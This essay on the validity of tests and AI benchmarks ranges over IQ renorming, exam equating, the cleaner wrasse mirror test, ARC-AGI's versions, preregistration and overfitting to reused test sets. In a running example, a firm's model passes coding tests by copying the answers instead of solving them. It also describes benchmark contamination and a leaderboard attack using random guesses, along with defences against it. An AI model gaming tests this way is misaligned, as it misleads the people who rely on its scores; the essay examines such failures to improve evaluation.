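An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people whom the publisher tested to set the norms, with the sample's average fixed at 100. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that Americans' average performance had been rising by roughly three points a decade, and he found large gains in many other countries. If this continued for 20 years without new norms, the average person would score about 106. Publishers therefore test a new sample from time to time and set its average at 100. Someone who scored 74 on the old norms might then score 68, which matters if a school or court uses 70 as a cut-off for intellectual disability.

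New norms make it possible again to compare a person with her contemporaries, but they don't explain what the rise in scores reflects. Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent, and concluded that the tests measured something only loosely related to intelligence. He faced the choice Cronbach and Meehl described, whether to count a surprising result against the test or against people's beliefs about intelligence.

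The firm shouldn't copy this practice for its release decision, because it needs a threshold that means the same thing every year. If it rescaled its scores each year so that the average new model got 50, a model would need to perform better to get the same score as other companies' models improved, even though its customers' invoices were no harder to sort.

### Linking two versions of a test

Exam boards write new questions every year, partly to prevent cheating, and the new version may be harder or easier than the old one. If this year's students get lower scores, the board has to work out whether the students are weaker or the questions are harder. One solution is to put some of the same questions on both versions. Suppose each version has 60 questions, of which 20 are shared:

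| | Last year's students, old version | This year's students, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Average on all 60 questions | 36 | 36 |
| Average on the 20 shared questions | 12 | 13 |

Suppose also that, in both years, scores on the whole exam are spread three times as widely as scores on the shared questions. A difference of one shared question then corresponds to three points on the whole exam. This year's students averaged one more correct answer on the shared questions than last year's, so the board estimates that they would have averaged 36 + 3 × (13 − 12) = 39 on the old version. They averaged only 36 on the new one, so the new version is three points harder. The board adds three points to everyone's score, or equivalently lowers a pass mark of 40 to 37.

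Suppose that four of the shared questions had appeared on a website. Last year 60% of students got each of the four right, and this year 85% did. That raises the average by 4 × 0.25 = 1 question, which accounts for the whole difference between the two years. The two groups did equally well on the other 16 questions, so this year's students are no better than last year's and would have averaged 36 on the old version, as they did on the new one. The board would therefore be giving the average student three unearned points.

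Students who never saw the website would benefit too. Without the leak, this year's average would have been 35, so the new version really is one point harder. These students deserve one extra point but would get three. The leak has therefore corrupted the scale for everyone, as well as the scores of those who cheated.

If the board compares the shared questions one by one, it will notice that four of them have become much easier. It could stop using those four to link the versions but still count them in the score. It would then add no points, which is right for the average student but deprives honest students of the point they deserve. It would be better to drop the four questions from the score as well. This year's students averaged 32.6 on the remaining 56 questions, so the board would add 3.4 points to bring the average back to 36.

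But the numbers would look the same if teachers had taught the topic of those four questions unusually well. In that case, dropping the questions would deny students credit for something they had learned. To tell which happened, the board needs evidence from outside the scores, such as the date the questions appeared online. Such evidence would also meet the independence condition.

The firm would need a similar procedure if it replaced 80 of its 100 tasks and wanted a score of 80 to mean the same thing as before. It would also have more trouble keeping the shared tasks secret, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text. A leak like the one in the example is close to normal for a public benchmark. Bean and colleagues warn that this training can expose models to test questions even when developers act in good faith. They point to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school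 mathematics problems, where models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions.

### How far AI evaluation has adopted these methods

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is the broadest check of whether AI researchers validate their tests. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the papers, chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

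The papers often gave little evidence that their benchmarks were valid. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure similar properties, which is the most basic check that Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Over a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on conveniently available data.

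These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, so *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far when it concludes from such findings that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

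Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for that evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks for the same property should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different properties should agree less. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four with formatting problems, and analysed the remaining 48.

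Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, because different benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly but did poorly on the second check, because rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other.

One of the clearest problems was with the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models. A typical question describes a man and a woman going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

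Desai and colleagues also estimated the effects of a shared property and a shared scoring format together, and found that format predicted agreement more strongly. Benchmarks that used a language model to judge free-form answers agreed especially closely. This gives the firm another reason to put little weight on agreement with a second benchmark that also uses hidden tests.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias", like coding ability, may cover several properties that needn't be correlated. Their analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything and make reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. But the method can detect real distinctions. Benchmarks that measure refusal of harmful requests and those that measure wrongful refusal of harmless ones gave strongly opposed rankings, as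 their designers intended.

Other routine methods from educational testing need results for each question, but benchmark developers usually publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish both, and introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Without question-level results, outsiders can't check for drifting questions as the exam board did. The paper also describes a benchmark for toxic language that could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use after 2024.

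Revalidation also depends on someone else running the test. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Human judgement needs checking too, but Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold across the field.

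### Which conclusions carry over to new cases

Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically form a chain. By this argument, even if the firm eventually has good evidence for its benchmark, and a separate study shows that customers are happy with its product, it can't conclude that models with high scores make customers happy. The benchmark tested a model working alone on short tasks. In the customer study, engineers may have corrected the model's programs before anyone used them, so a model with a much lower score might have done just as well.

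The customer study can still justify selling that product to similar customers, but not releasing the next model on the basis of that model's score. Reynolds would have the firm connect the two findings by comparing what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. Where these differ, the firm needs further evidence for the connection.

Reynolds gives a real case from legal research software. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of the way the tools retrieved documents. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds's audit organises evidence and is not a tested method of prediction, but it would have shown that the vendors had no evidence linking the tools' design to the accuracy of their answers.

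### Whether human constructs exist in models

A deeper objection is that AI evaluators may be testing for properties that models don't have. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", and much of the evidence behind human tests depends on facts about people. If a job applicant writes a program that prices five parcels correctly, an employer can safely assume that she could price a sixth, because people who can do the first can almost always do the second. The firm's model got all five right by copying the answers, so the same score was almost worthless as evidence that it could price a sixth.

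The findings on reasoning and knowledge give this objection some support. People routinely distinguish knowing a lot from reasoning well, but the benchmarks for these properties did not separate models this way. General ability could explain this, or the benchmarks could be bad at telling the two apart. The results therefore show that evaluators can't take the distinction for granted, but not that it is meaningless for models.

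A defender of psychometrics can reply that its logic doesn't require human test-takers. A construct is justified if it supports predictions that come true, and researchers can test predictions about models. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, whose 2026 argument Reynolds reports, wants evaluators to build networks that link AI capabilities to testable predictions. The opposition between refusing too little and refusing too much is a first step toward such a network, since researchers found it in the behaviour of models instead of borrowing it from tests of people.

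This reply seems right, but it means that evaluators can use the methods of human testing but not its evidence. The methods are also harder to apply to models. An exam board may have hundreds of thousands of students, while each dataset in the new archive covers between 11 and 252 models, and many models are closely related. Human populations also change slowly enough for a test publisher to wait years before setting new norms. A developer can change how it trains its next model within months, so evaluators may have to repeat their checks far more often.

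## When an unexpected pass counts against the test

Suppose the firm runs its coding test on a very small model that it uses only to finish sentences in emails. None of the engineers thinks this model can program, but it scores 85. They now hold three beliefs that can't all be true:

1. Any model that scores 80 or more can program.
2. The small model scored 85.
3. The small model can't program.

Any two of these claims imply that the third is false, so the engineers have to give up at least one, but logic alone doesn't determine which. They could decide that the test is faulty, find that the small model never passed (perhaps because someone had mixed up the files), or admit that they had underestimated the model. Biologists have argued since 2019 over a similar case, in which a fish unexpectedly passed a test.

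### The mirror test and the cleaner wrasse

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported how chimpanzees respond to mirrors. In the test based on his work, an experimenter marks an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it investigates the mark on itself. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) explains that great apes do this without training and that rhesus monkeys never do. Gallup concluded that species that pass are self-aware. Researchers later reported passes by dolphins, elephants and magpies, which fitted the common belief that only a few large-brained species are self-aware.

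Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, tested the cleaner wrasse, a finger-sized fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. They put mirrors in the tanks of ten wrasse. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but within a week they had stopped fighting and begun doing odd things near the glass, such as swimming upside down. The researchers then gave eight fish an injection under the skin that left a brown spot resembling a parasite. Many fish species scrape themselves against surfaces to remove parasites. Of the four fish marked on the throat, where they could see the spot only in the mirror, three scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so before the marking, after an injection of transparent gel, or while the mirror was covered.

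Four fish is a small sample, and the researchers chose what to count partly by looking at the results. They ignored face scraping because some fish did it without a visible mark, and relied on throat scraping because it never happened in the other conditions. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule about revised scoring, they needed to repeat the experiment on new fish.

Kohda and colleagues described three ways to interpret their results, which match the three ways out of the firm's problem. Readers could deny that the wrasse had passed, accept that it had passed and was self-aware, or accept that it had passed but deny that passing shows self-awareness. The researchers chose the last, because they thought the fish recognised the body in the mirror as their own but didn't need self-awareness to do so. They also challenged anyone who denied the pass to explain why scraping counts for dolphins, which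 have no hands either. Without an objective standard, they warned, critics risked "setting moving goal posts".

The journal's reviewers disagreed about the paper, and de Waal, its academic editor, published a reply alongside it. He denied that the fish had passed. The injected mark was probably painful or irritating. The transparent gel showed that irritation alone didn't cause the scraping, but irritation combined with a visible mark might have. Rhesus monkeys ignore a purely visual mark, but monkeys with surgical implants in their heads have used mirrors to groom around the implants. He also pointed out that scraping is a fixed movement in many fish, and that the wrasse might have seen what looked like another fish with a parasite, though he admitted that scraping its own throat would be a strange response. He concluded that the wrasse understood mirrors about as well as monkeys do, and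 less well than apes.

He also thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, and wants researchers to use many more tests, including some that don't depend on sight. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* similarly distinguishes several grades of self-consciousness. One is awareness of one's own body as a lasting object, which the mirror test plausibly requires. If self-awareness does come in grades, biologists can escape the inconsistency by separating them. The wrasse may have the grade that the test detects but lack the higher grades people had in mind when they said fish aren't self-aware.

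*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) answered the worry about sample size. All 14 new fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, and only when they had a mirror. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023), fish that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they became less aggressive towards pictures with their own face, even on a stranger's body, but still attacked strangers' faces. Irritation from a mark can't easily explain this difference.

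The psychologist Alain Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, objected that some unknown mechanism might explain these results. This objection is weak unless someone names the mechanism, since people could say the same about chimpanzees. His better objection is that even if the fish have a mental image of their own faces, that would be only one small part of self-awareness.

Masanori Kohda, the first author of the 2019 study, later changed his mind. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) concluded that the wrasse is self-aware and that many species that failed the test may be too. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) were more cautious. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, they listed the wrasse among species that have shown self-awareness in mirror tests,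 but only "to some extent".

### How two observers can learn opposite lessons from one pass

Probability theory shows why reasonable people can disagree about such a result. Suppose two biologists both give the mirror test a 0.8 probability of being valid. If it is valid, every self-aware species passes and no others do. If it is invalid, every species has a 0.5 chance of passing, self-aware or not. The biologists differ only in what they believed about the wrasse beforehand. The sceptic gave it a 0.05 probability of being self-aware, and her colleague gave it 0.5.

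The table shows how many passes each of them would expect in 1,000 cases like this one:

| | Sceptic | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Test valid, species self-aware | 40 | 400 |
| Test valid, species not self-aware | 0 | 0 |
| Test invalid, species self-aware | 5 | 50 |
| Test invalid, species not self-aware | 95 | 50 |
| All passes | 140 | 500 |
| Probability that the test is valid, after a pass | 40/140 = 0.29 | 400/500 = 0.80 |
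| Probability that the species is self-aware, after a pass | 45/140 = 0.32 | 450/500 = 0.90 |

The sceptic now thinks the test is probably invalid. Her colleague trusts it as much as before and is nearly certain that the wrasse is self-aware. Neither has made a mistake. In general, a pass lowers an observer's confidence in the test if she thought the subject was less likely to have the property than to pass an invalid test.

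But the sceptic can't attribute the surprising result entirely to a flaw in the test. The result should also make her more than six times as confident as before that the wrasse is self-aware. If she declares the test broken and still puts the probability that the wrasse is self-aware at only 0.05, she is ignoring evidence.

She also has to reconsider the chimpanzees. Suppose she originally gave them a 0.5 probability of being self-aware, and raised it to 0.9 when they passed. If the wrasse then passes the same test, her confidence in the chimpanzees should fall to 0.64, because she now trusts the test less. Kohda and colleagues were therefore right in 2019 that nobody can dismiss the fish's result without revising other conclusions. But they went too far in calling it illogical to draw different conclusions about different species from the same result. The sceptic gives the chimpanzees 0.64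 and the wrasse 0.32 because she started with different evidence about them. De Waal, for instance, has often seen chimpanzees use his sunglasses as a mirror to inspect their teeth.

A second test can change the sceptic's mind. Suppose the photograph test is also valid with probability 0.8, and its possible faults are independent of the mirror test's. If the wrasse passes both, the sceptic should raise her probability that it is self-aware to 0.81. Her confidence in the mirror test should also recover, from 0.29 to 0.72, because the first pass now looks correct. The actual tests weren't fully independent, because the same group ran both and the fish had already spent time with mirrors.

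The same arithmetic applies to unexpected failures. If someone is 95% sure that a species is self-aware and it fails the mirror test, her confidence in the test should fall to 0.29, and she should still think the species is probably self-aware. So it's reasonable for Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, given their views, to suggest that many failures are misleading. The suggestion is also plausible in itself, since only about 65% of human infants pass by 18 months. But if they treated every pass as evidence of self-awareness and every failure as a fault in the test, no result could count against their view. They need separate evidence that a particular species failed for some reason other than a lack of self-awareness, such as poor eyesight or a lack of interest in marks.

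### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that critics move the goalposts. A critic says a task requires real intelligence, a program does it, and the critic then says the task never required intelligence. If she can do this every time, no achievement could persuade her.

The complaint is strongest against critics who treated earlier failures as evidence. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) called the poor scores of leading AI systems on a set of puzzles "clear evidence of the conceptual limitations" holding back progress. If a failure lowers the probability that a system has some property, a pass must raise it, so critics who count failures as evidence must also give passes some weight.

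The critic can reply that a pass and a failure needn't be equally strong evidence. Someone who can't add can't be an accountant, but many people who can add couldn't be accountants either. She can also say that test designers rarely foresee every shortcut. The firm thought that only a real programmer could pass its parcel tests until a model copied the answers. Anyone who then called the test faulty would have been right, even though they were changing the standard after seeing the result.

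The two biologists show the limits of this defence. If a critic starts with a credence of 0.05 and an AI system passes two tests with unrelated faults, her credence should rise to 0.81. If she has replaced the test twice and her credence is still 0.05, the complaint against her is justified. But if the same shortcut works on both tests, the second pass gives her much less evidence. The critic therefore has to say what was wrong with the old test and show that the new one doesn't share the fault.

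A justified revision differs from an excuse in two ways. First, the critic can demonstrate the defect without citing who passed, as the independence condition requires. Second, she proposes a new test and says beforehand which result would prove her wrong. The firm's engineers can't call their test faulty just because the small model scored 85. But they could run the model's programs on inputs it hasn't seen, and agree in advance that if the programs still work, the model can program. De Waal's objection to the irritating mark fares well by this standard, because the evidence about monkeys with implants came from earlier research. By demanding a purely visual mark, he also told researchers how to answer the objection.

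### Why ARC-AGI-1 had two successors

The puzzles that Chollet and colleagues discussed belong to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do.

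Researchers could show that ARC-AGI-1 had a defect years before leading AI models did well on it. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of ready-made grid operations, and all the entries put together could solve 49%. Anyone could inspect these programs and see that they weren't generally intelligent, so a system could solve about half the puzzles without the property the benchmark was meant to measure. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reported that a tiny model trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of a public set of the puzzles. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests the same defect.

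ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version keeps the grids but requires more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Cognizant's single model solved only about 17% of it, which suggests the change made this shortcut less useful. ARC Prize also gave AI systems some credit for succeeding on the first version, which it said had identified the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". A pass should likewise lead the sceptical biologist to trust the test less and the subject more.

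ARC Prize then changed the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to explore each one to learn how it works and what counts as winning. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the games test abilities such as exploration and planning that the static puzzles left out. ARC Prize previewed the games publicly in July 2025, and that year's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%, so the new format wasn't a hurried response to a competitor beating the old one.

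Another reason for the change does come from how high-scoring models behaved. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The model then has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with both earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given only grids of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score was due to that. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones to make such training less useful.

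The foundation calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target", but the target can still be reached. ARC Prize's definition of AGI hasn't changed, and it implies that the series should stop when designers can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than AI does.

ARC Prize also took a risk with the third version. Leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet thought any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the systems could win.

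The improvement came within six months. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wondered whether such results would turn out to be a "fleeting artifact". In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, where it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation about moves now held only for brute-force systems, and called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. It declined to call Astra AGI because, as it had said at the launch, a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof. This is a fair reply, since ARC Prize said so beforehand, but it should still be much more confident than it was in March that AI is close to AGI by its definition.

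ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A benchmark for these would be harder to defend as a continuation of the series. ARC-AGI-3 included a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public had finished it on their first attempt. Few people could improve an AI system, so a model that failed to do so might still learn as efficiently as the public does. Unless ARC Prize finds versions of these tasks that ordinary people can do, it would be testing a different property from the one it set out to measure.

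## Reasons for fixing a procedure before the results are known

If ARC Prize had waited until after Astra's result to say that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, readers would have suspected an excuse, even though the argument would have been the same.

In *Reasoning from Samples*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gives two rules for drawing conclusions about a whole group from part of it. The sample must be random, and the property the researcher is counting must not be "determined by the character of the particular sample taken". Peirce called the second rule predesignation, because the researcher has to designate the property before looking at the sample.

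An example Peirce used in 1883 shows what can go wrong when a procedure is chosen after the results are known. He took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. If you subtract the smaller digit of each age from the larger and divide by three, the remainder is always one. Five random ages would share this property less than one time in a hundred, yet nobody would expect the sixth poet's age to have it. Numbers have so many arithmetical properties that any five ages will share some.

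The firm could make the same mistake with its April results. Suppose an engineer notices that the model solved all nine tasks involving dates and concludes that it is especially good with dates. A model that solves 78% of tasks, whatever their subject, has an 11% chance of solving any particular nine. If the engineer can think of 20 ways to group nine tasks, the model will have solved every task in about two of those groups by luck. Under Peirce's rule, she can still take the idea from the April results, but she has to test it on new tasks.

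### Whether predicting a fact counts for more than explaining it afterwards

Philosophers have long disagreed about a more general version of Peirce's rule. The question is whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to accommodate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, which provides the extra support, and that the timing adds nothing if they are only guessing.

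Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the coin is tossed, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. She is far more likely to have a reliable method than to have guessed 99 tosses correctly.

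But Marc Lange pointed out that the difference disappears if the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both people then predict tails next, and we trust them about equally because we can see the pattern ourselves. A successful prediction is therefore most valuable when we can't see what connects the cases and have to judge whether the predictor knows something we don't.

John Worrall, who argued with Laudan about fixed principles, also denies that timing matters in itself. He asks whether scientists needed the data to fill a gap in the theory. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work that out from the stripes the light makes after passing through two slits. The stripes then fit the theory, but they can't show that light is a wave, because the physicist assumed this to calculate the wavelength.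 She can then use the wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment, which does test the theory.

Similarly, suppose the firm chose how many hidden tests a program must pass so that its April model would reach a score of 80. That score would then be no evidence that the model is good, although the next model's score under the same rule could be evidence of how good that model is.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the danger of accommodation as overfitting. Data usually contain some random error, and a flexible enough theory can fit the error along with the real pattern. It then makes worse predictions than a simpler theory that fits the data less closely. One standard correction measures a theory's fit by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, then subtracts one for each adjustable number in the theory. A theory with ten adjustable numbers and a fit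 of −45 scores −55, so it ranks below one with three adjustable numbers and a fit of −50, which scores −53.

Anyone who can calculate these scores doesn't need to know which theory came first. But if we can't see how two scientists built their theories, and only one of them successfully predicted new data, that success is evidence that she didn't overfit. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting.

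This seems the right way to understand a dated plan. Anyone can check the repair to the invoice test against the task description, no matter when the repair was made. But a customer who sees only the final score doesn't know how many other rules the firm considered, and the plan's date gives her some assurance that the firm didn't choose the rule to fit the score.

A dated plan can also tempt people to cheat. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data a scientist accommodated are less likely to be fabricated than data she predicted. A scientist who can still adjust her theory to fit the data has less need to fake them. If the firm publicly commits to a threshold of 80 and can't change its scoring rule, it has more reason to rerun the test secretly until the model passes. The firm should therefore keep a record of every run as well as the plan.

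### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes more exactly what early planning protects, which is the severity of a test. She says that a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A test's severity depends on everything that could have led to a pass, including any choices people made during the evaluation.

Suppose the firm's model can solve only 70% of the programming tasks its customers might set. If the firm draws 100 of these tasks at random, the model has a 1.6% chance of scoring 80 or more. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model can solve more than 70%. But if the firm draws up to ten separate sets of 100 tasks and stops as soon as the model passes one, the chance of a pass rises to about 15%. The same pass is much weaker evidence if the firm was prepared to try ten sets.

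Mayo thinks people may sometimes use the same data to form a claim and to support it. If a teacher calculates that her class's average exam score is 560, her claim comes entirely from the data, but it wouldn't have fitted the data if it were false. Scientists can also be right to discard a result after seeing it. In 1919, two expeditions photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity. One set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers rejected it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks the evidence about the mirror justified this, though the philosopher Robert Hudson has questioned the quality of that evidence.

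The firm's repair of the invoice test resembles the decision about the mirror. If the hidden test had been sound, the engineer would probably not have found a requirement in it that was missing from the task description. This argument doesn't justify her decision to check only the failures.

### Why running only one analysis isn't enough

Researchers in the 1950s looked for correlations between many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. They found several high ones. Mayo cites the study to explain why she opposes choosing a hypothesis after seeing such results. With so many pairs, some were likely to correlate by chance.

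Suppose the firm wants to show that its new model is better than its old one, but the two are equally good. It compares them on 14 types of task, with separate tasks for each. It uses the common 5% significance level, so each comparison has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real. The chance that none of the 14 comparisons does so is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the firm has about a 51% chance of finding at least one false difference.

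The firm could correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Dividing 5% by 14 gives a significance level of about 0.36% for each one, which keeps the chance of any false finding just below 5%. But a reader can check this correction only if she knows there were 14 comparisons. If the firm announces only that its new model is significantly better at invoices, she can't tell whether it planned to test only invoices or made 14 comparisons and reported the one that came out significant by chance.

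Suppose the firm's analyst looks at a chart of the results before choosing a single comparison to run. The new model seems furthest ahead on invoices, so she tests invoices. If it had seemed furthest ahead on web pages, she would have tested those instead. She can truthfully say that she ran only one test, but if she always picks the type with the clearest difference, she will report a false finding whenever any of the 14 comparisons would have produced one. Her chance of error is therefore still 51%. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. An analyst can make this mistake without intending to deceive, because each choice looks sensible given the data.

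*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) measured how much such choices can change the results. The project took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave each study's data to at least five independent analysts, who used their own best judgement. Only 34% of the comparable results were close to the original, although 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

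None of these analysts had a product to release. A firm with a preferred answer has at least as many defensible analyses to choose from. If it names one before seeing the results, it can't pick the one with the most favourable result afterwards, though the analysis it names may not be the best.

### Test sets that developers use again and again

AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they use the same test for many models. A test score is only an estimate of how well a model would do on all tasks of that kind. If a company tests enough models, some will score too high by luck, and the company is likely to choose those.

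There is a limit to how badly this can go if the company chooses all its models in advance. Suppose it draws n tasks at random and marks each as right or wrong. For one model, a result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the score will be wrong by more than e with a probability of at most 2exp(−2ne²). For k models, the probability that any score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for e gives:

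e = √(ln(2k/d) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − d, no model's score is wrong by more than e. For 100 models, 1,000 tasks and d = 0.05, e is √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or about 0.064. The table gives the same limit in percentage points for other cases, with d = 0.05 throughout:

| Models chosen in advance | Limit with 100 tasks | Limit with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 6.4 |
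| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 9.4 |

The number of tasks matters more than the number of models, which has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With only 100 tasks, the firm can't rule out an error of 13.6 points by this method even for a single model, and its model was two points short of the release threshold. Typical errors are smaller than these limits but can easily exceed two points.

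The formula no longer holds if a developer uses the earlier scores to build later models. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers submits 99 sets of random guesses. Each set will get about half right, some slightly more and others slightly less. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so all 99 would now score slightly above half. For the 100th submission, he answers each question by majority vote among the 99 sets. This will score about 60% on the test, although he would still get only about half of any new questions right.

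The error is about 10 points, well above the limit of 6.4 for 100 models and 1,000 questions. The formula uses the number of models the developer submits, but when his choices depend on earlier scores, it has to cover every model he might have submitted, as in the garden of forking paths. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so there are 1,001 possible second submissions, over a million possible third ones, and so on. For 100 submissions, the limit rises to about 59 points, which is too high to be useful.

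In 2015, computer scientists proposed two remedies. One was the reusable holdout, designed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which keeps some data hidden from the developer and lets him check models against it only through a program. If a model gets 82% on his own practice data and 81% on the hidden data, the program reports 82%, so he learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. If another model gets 90% on the practice data but 81% on the hidden data, the program reports a score close to 81%, with a little random noise added, so he learns that the model does worse on the hidden data. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy reports before he needs new hidden data.

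Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who described the attack with random guesses, proposed the Ladder algorithm for competitions with a public ranking. The algorithm reports a new score only if the submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the margin is five points, the developer with 99 sets of guesses will usually see 50% every time. He can't tell which sets were slightly better than chance, so the majority vote no longer helps him. But an honest developer can't see small improvements either.

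Reusing a test has sometimes done less damage than it could in theory. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images but ranked in almost the same order, which suggests that the new images were harder, rather than that researchers had overfitted the old ones. But those researchers were mostly trying to build better models. A company that needs two more points to release a product has a stronger reason to tune its product to the test. It could limit this by keeping a second set of tasks that it uses only for release decisions and replaces regularly.

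### What happened when researchers registered their plans

Many scientists took up preregistration because published findings often failed to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size. Only 55.1% of the findings replicated.

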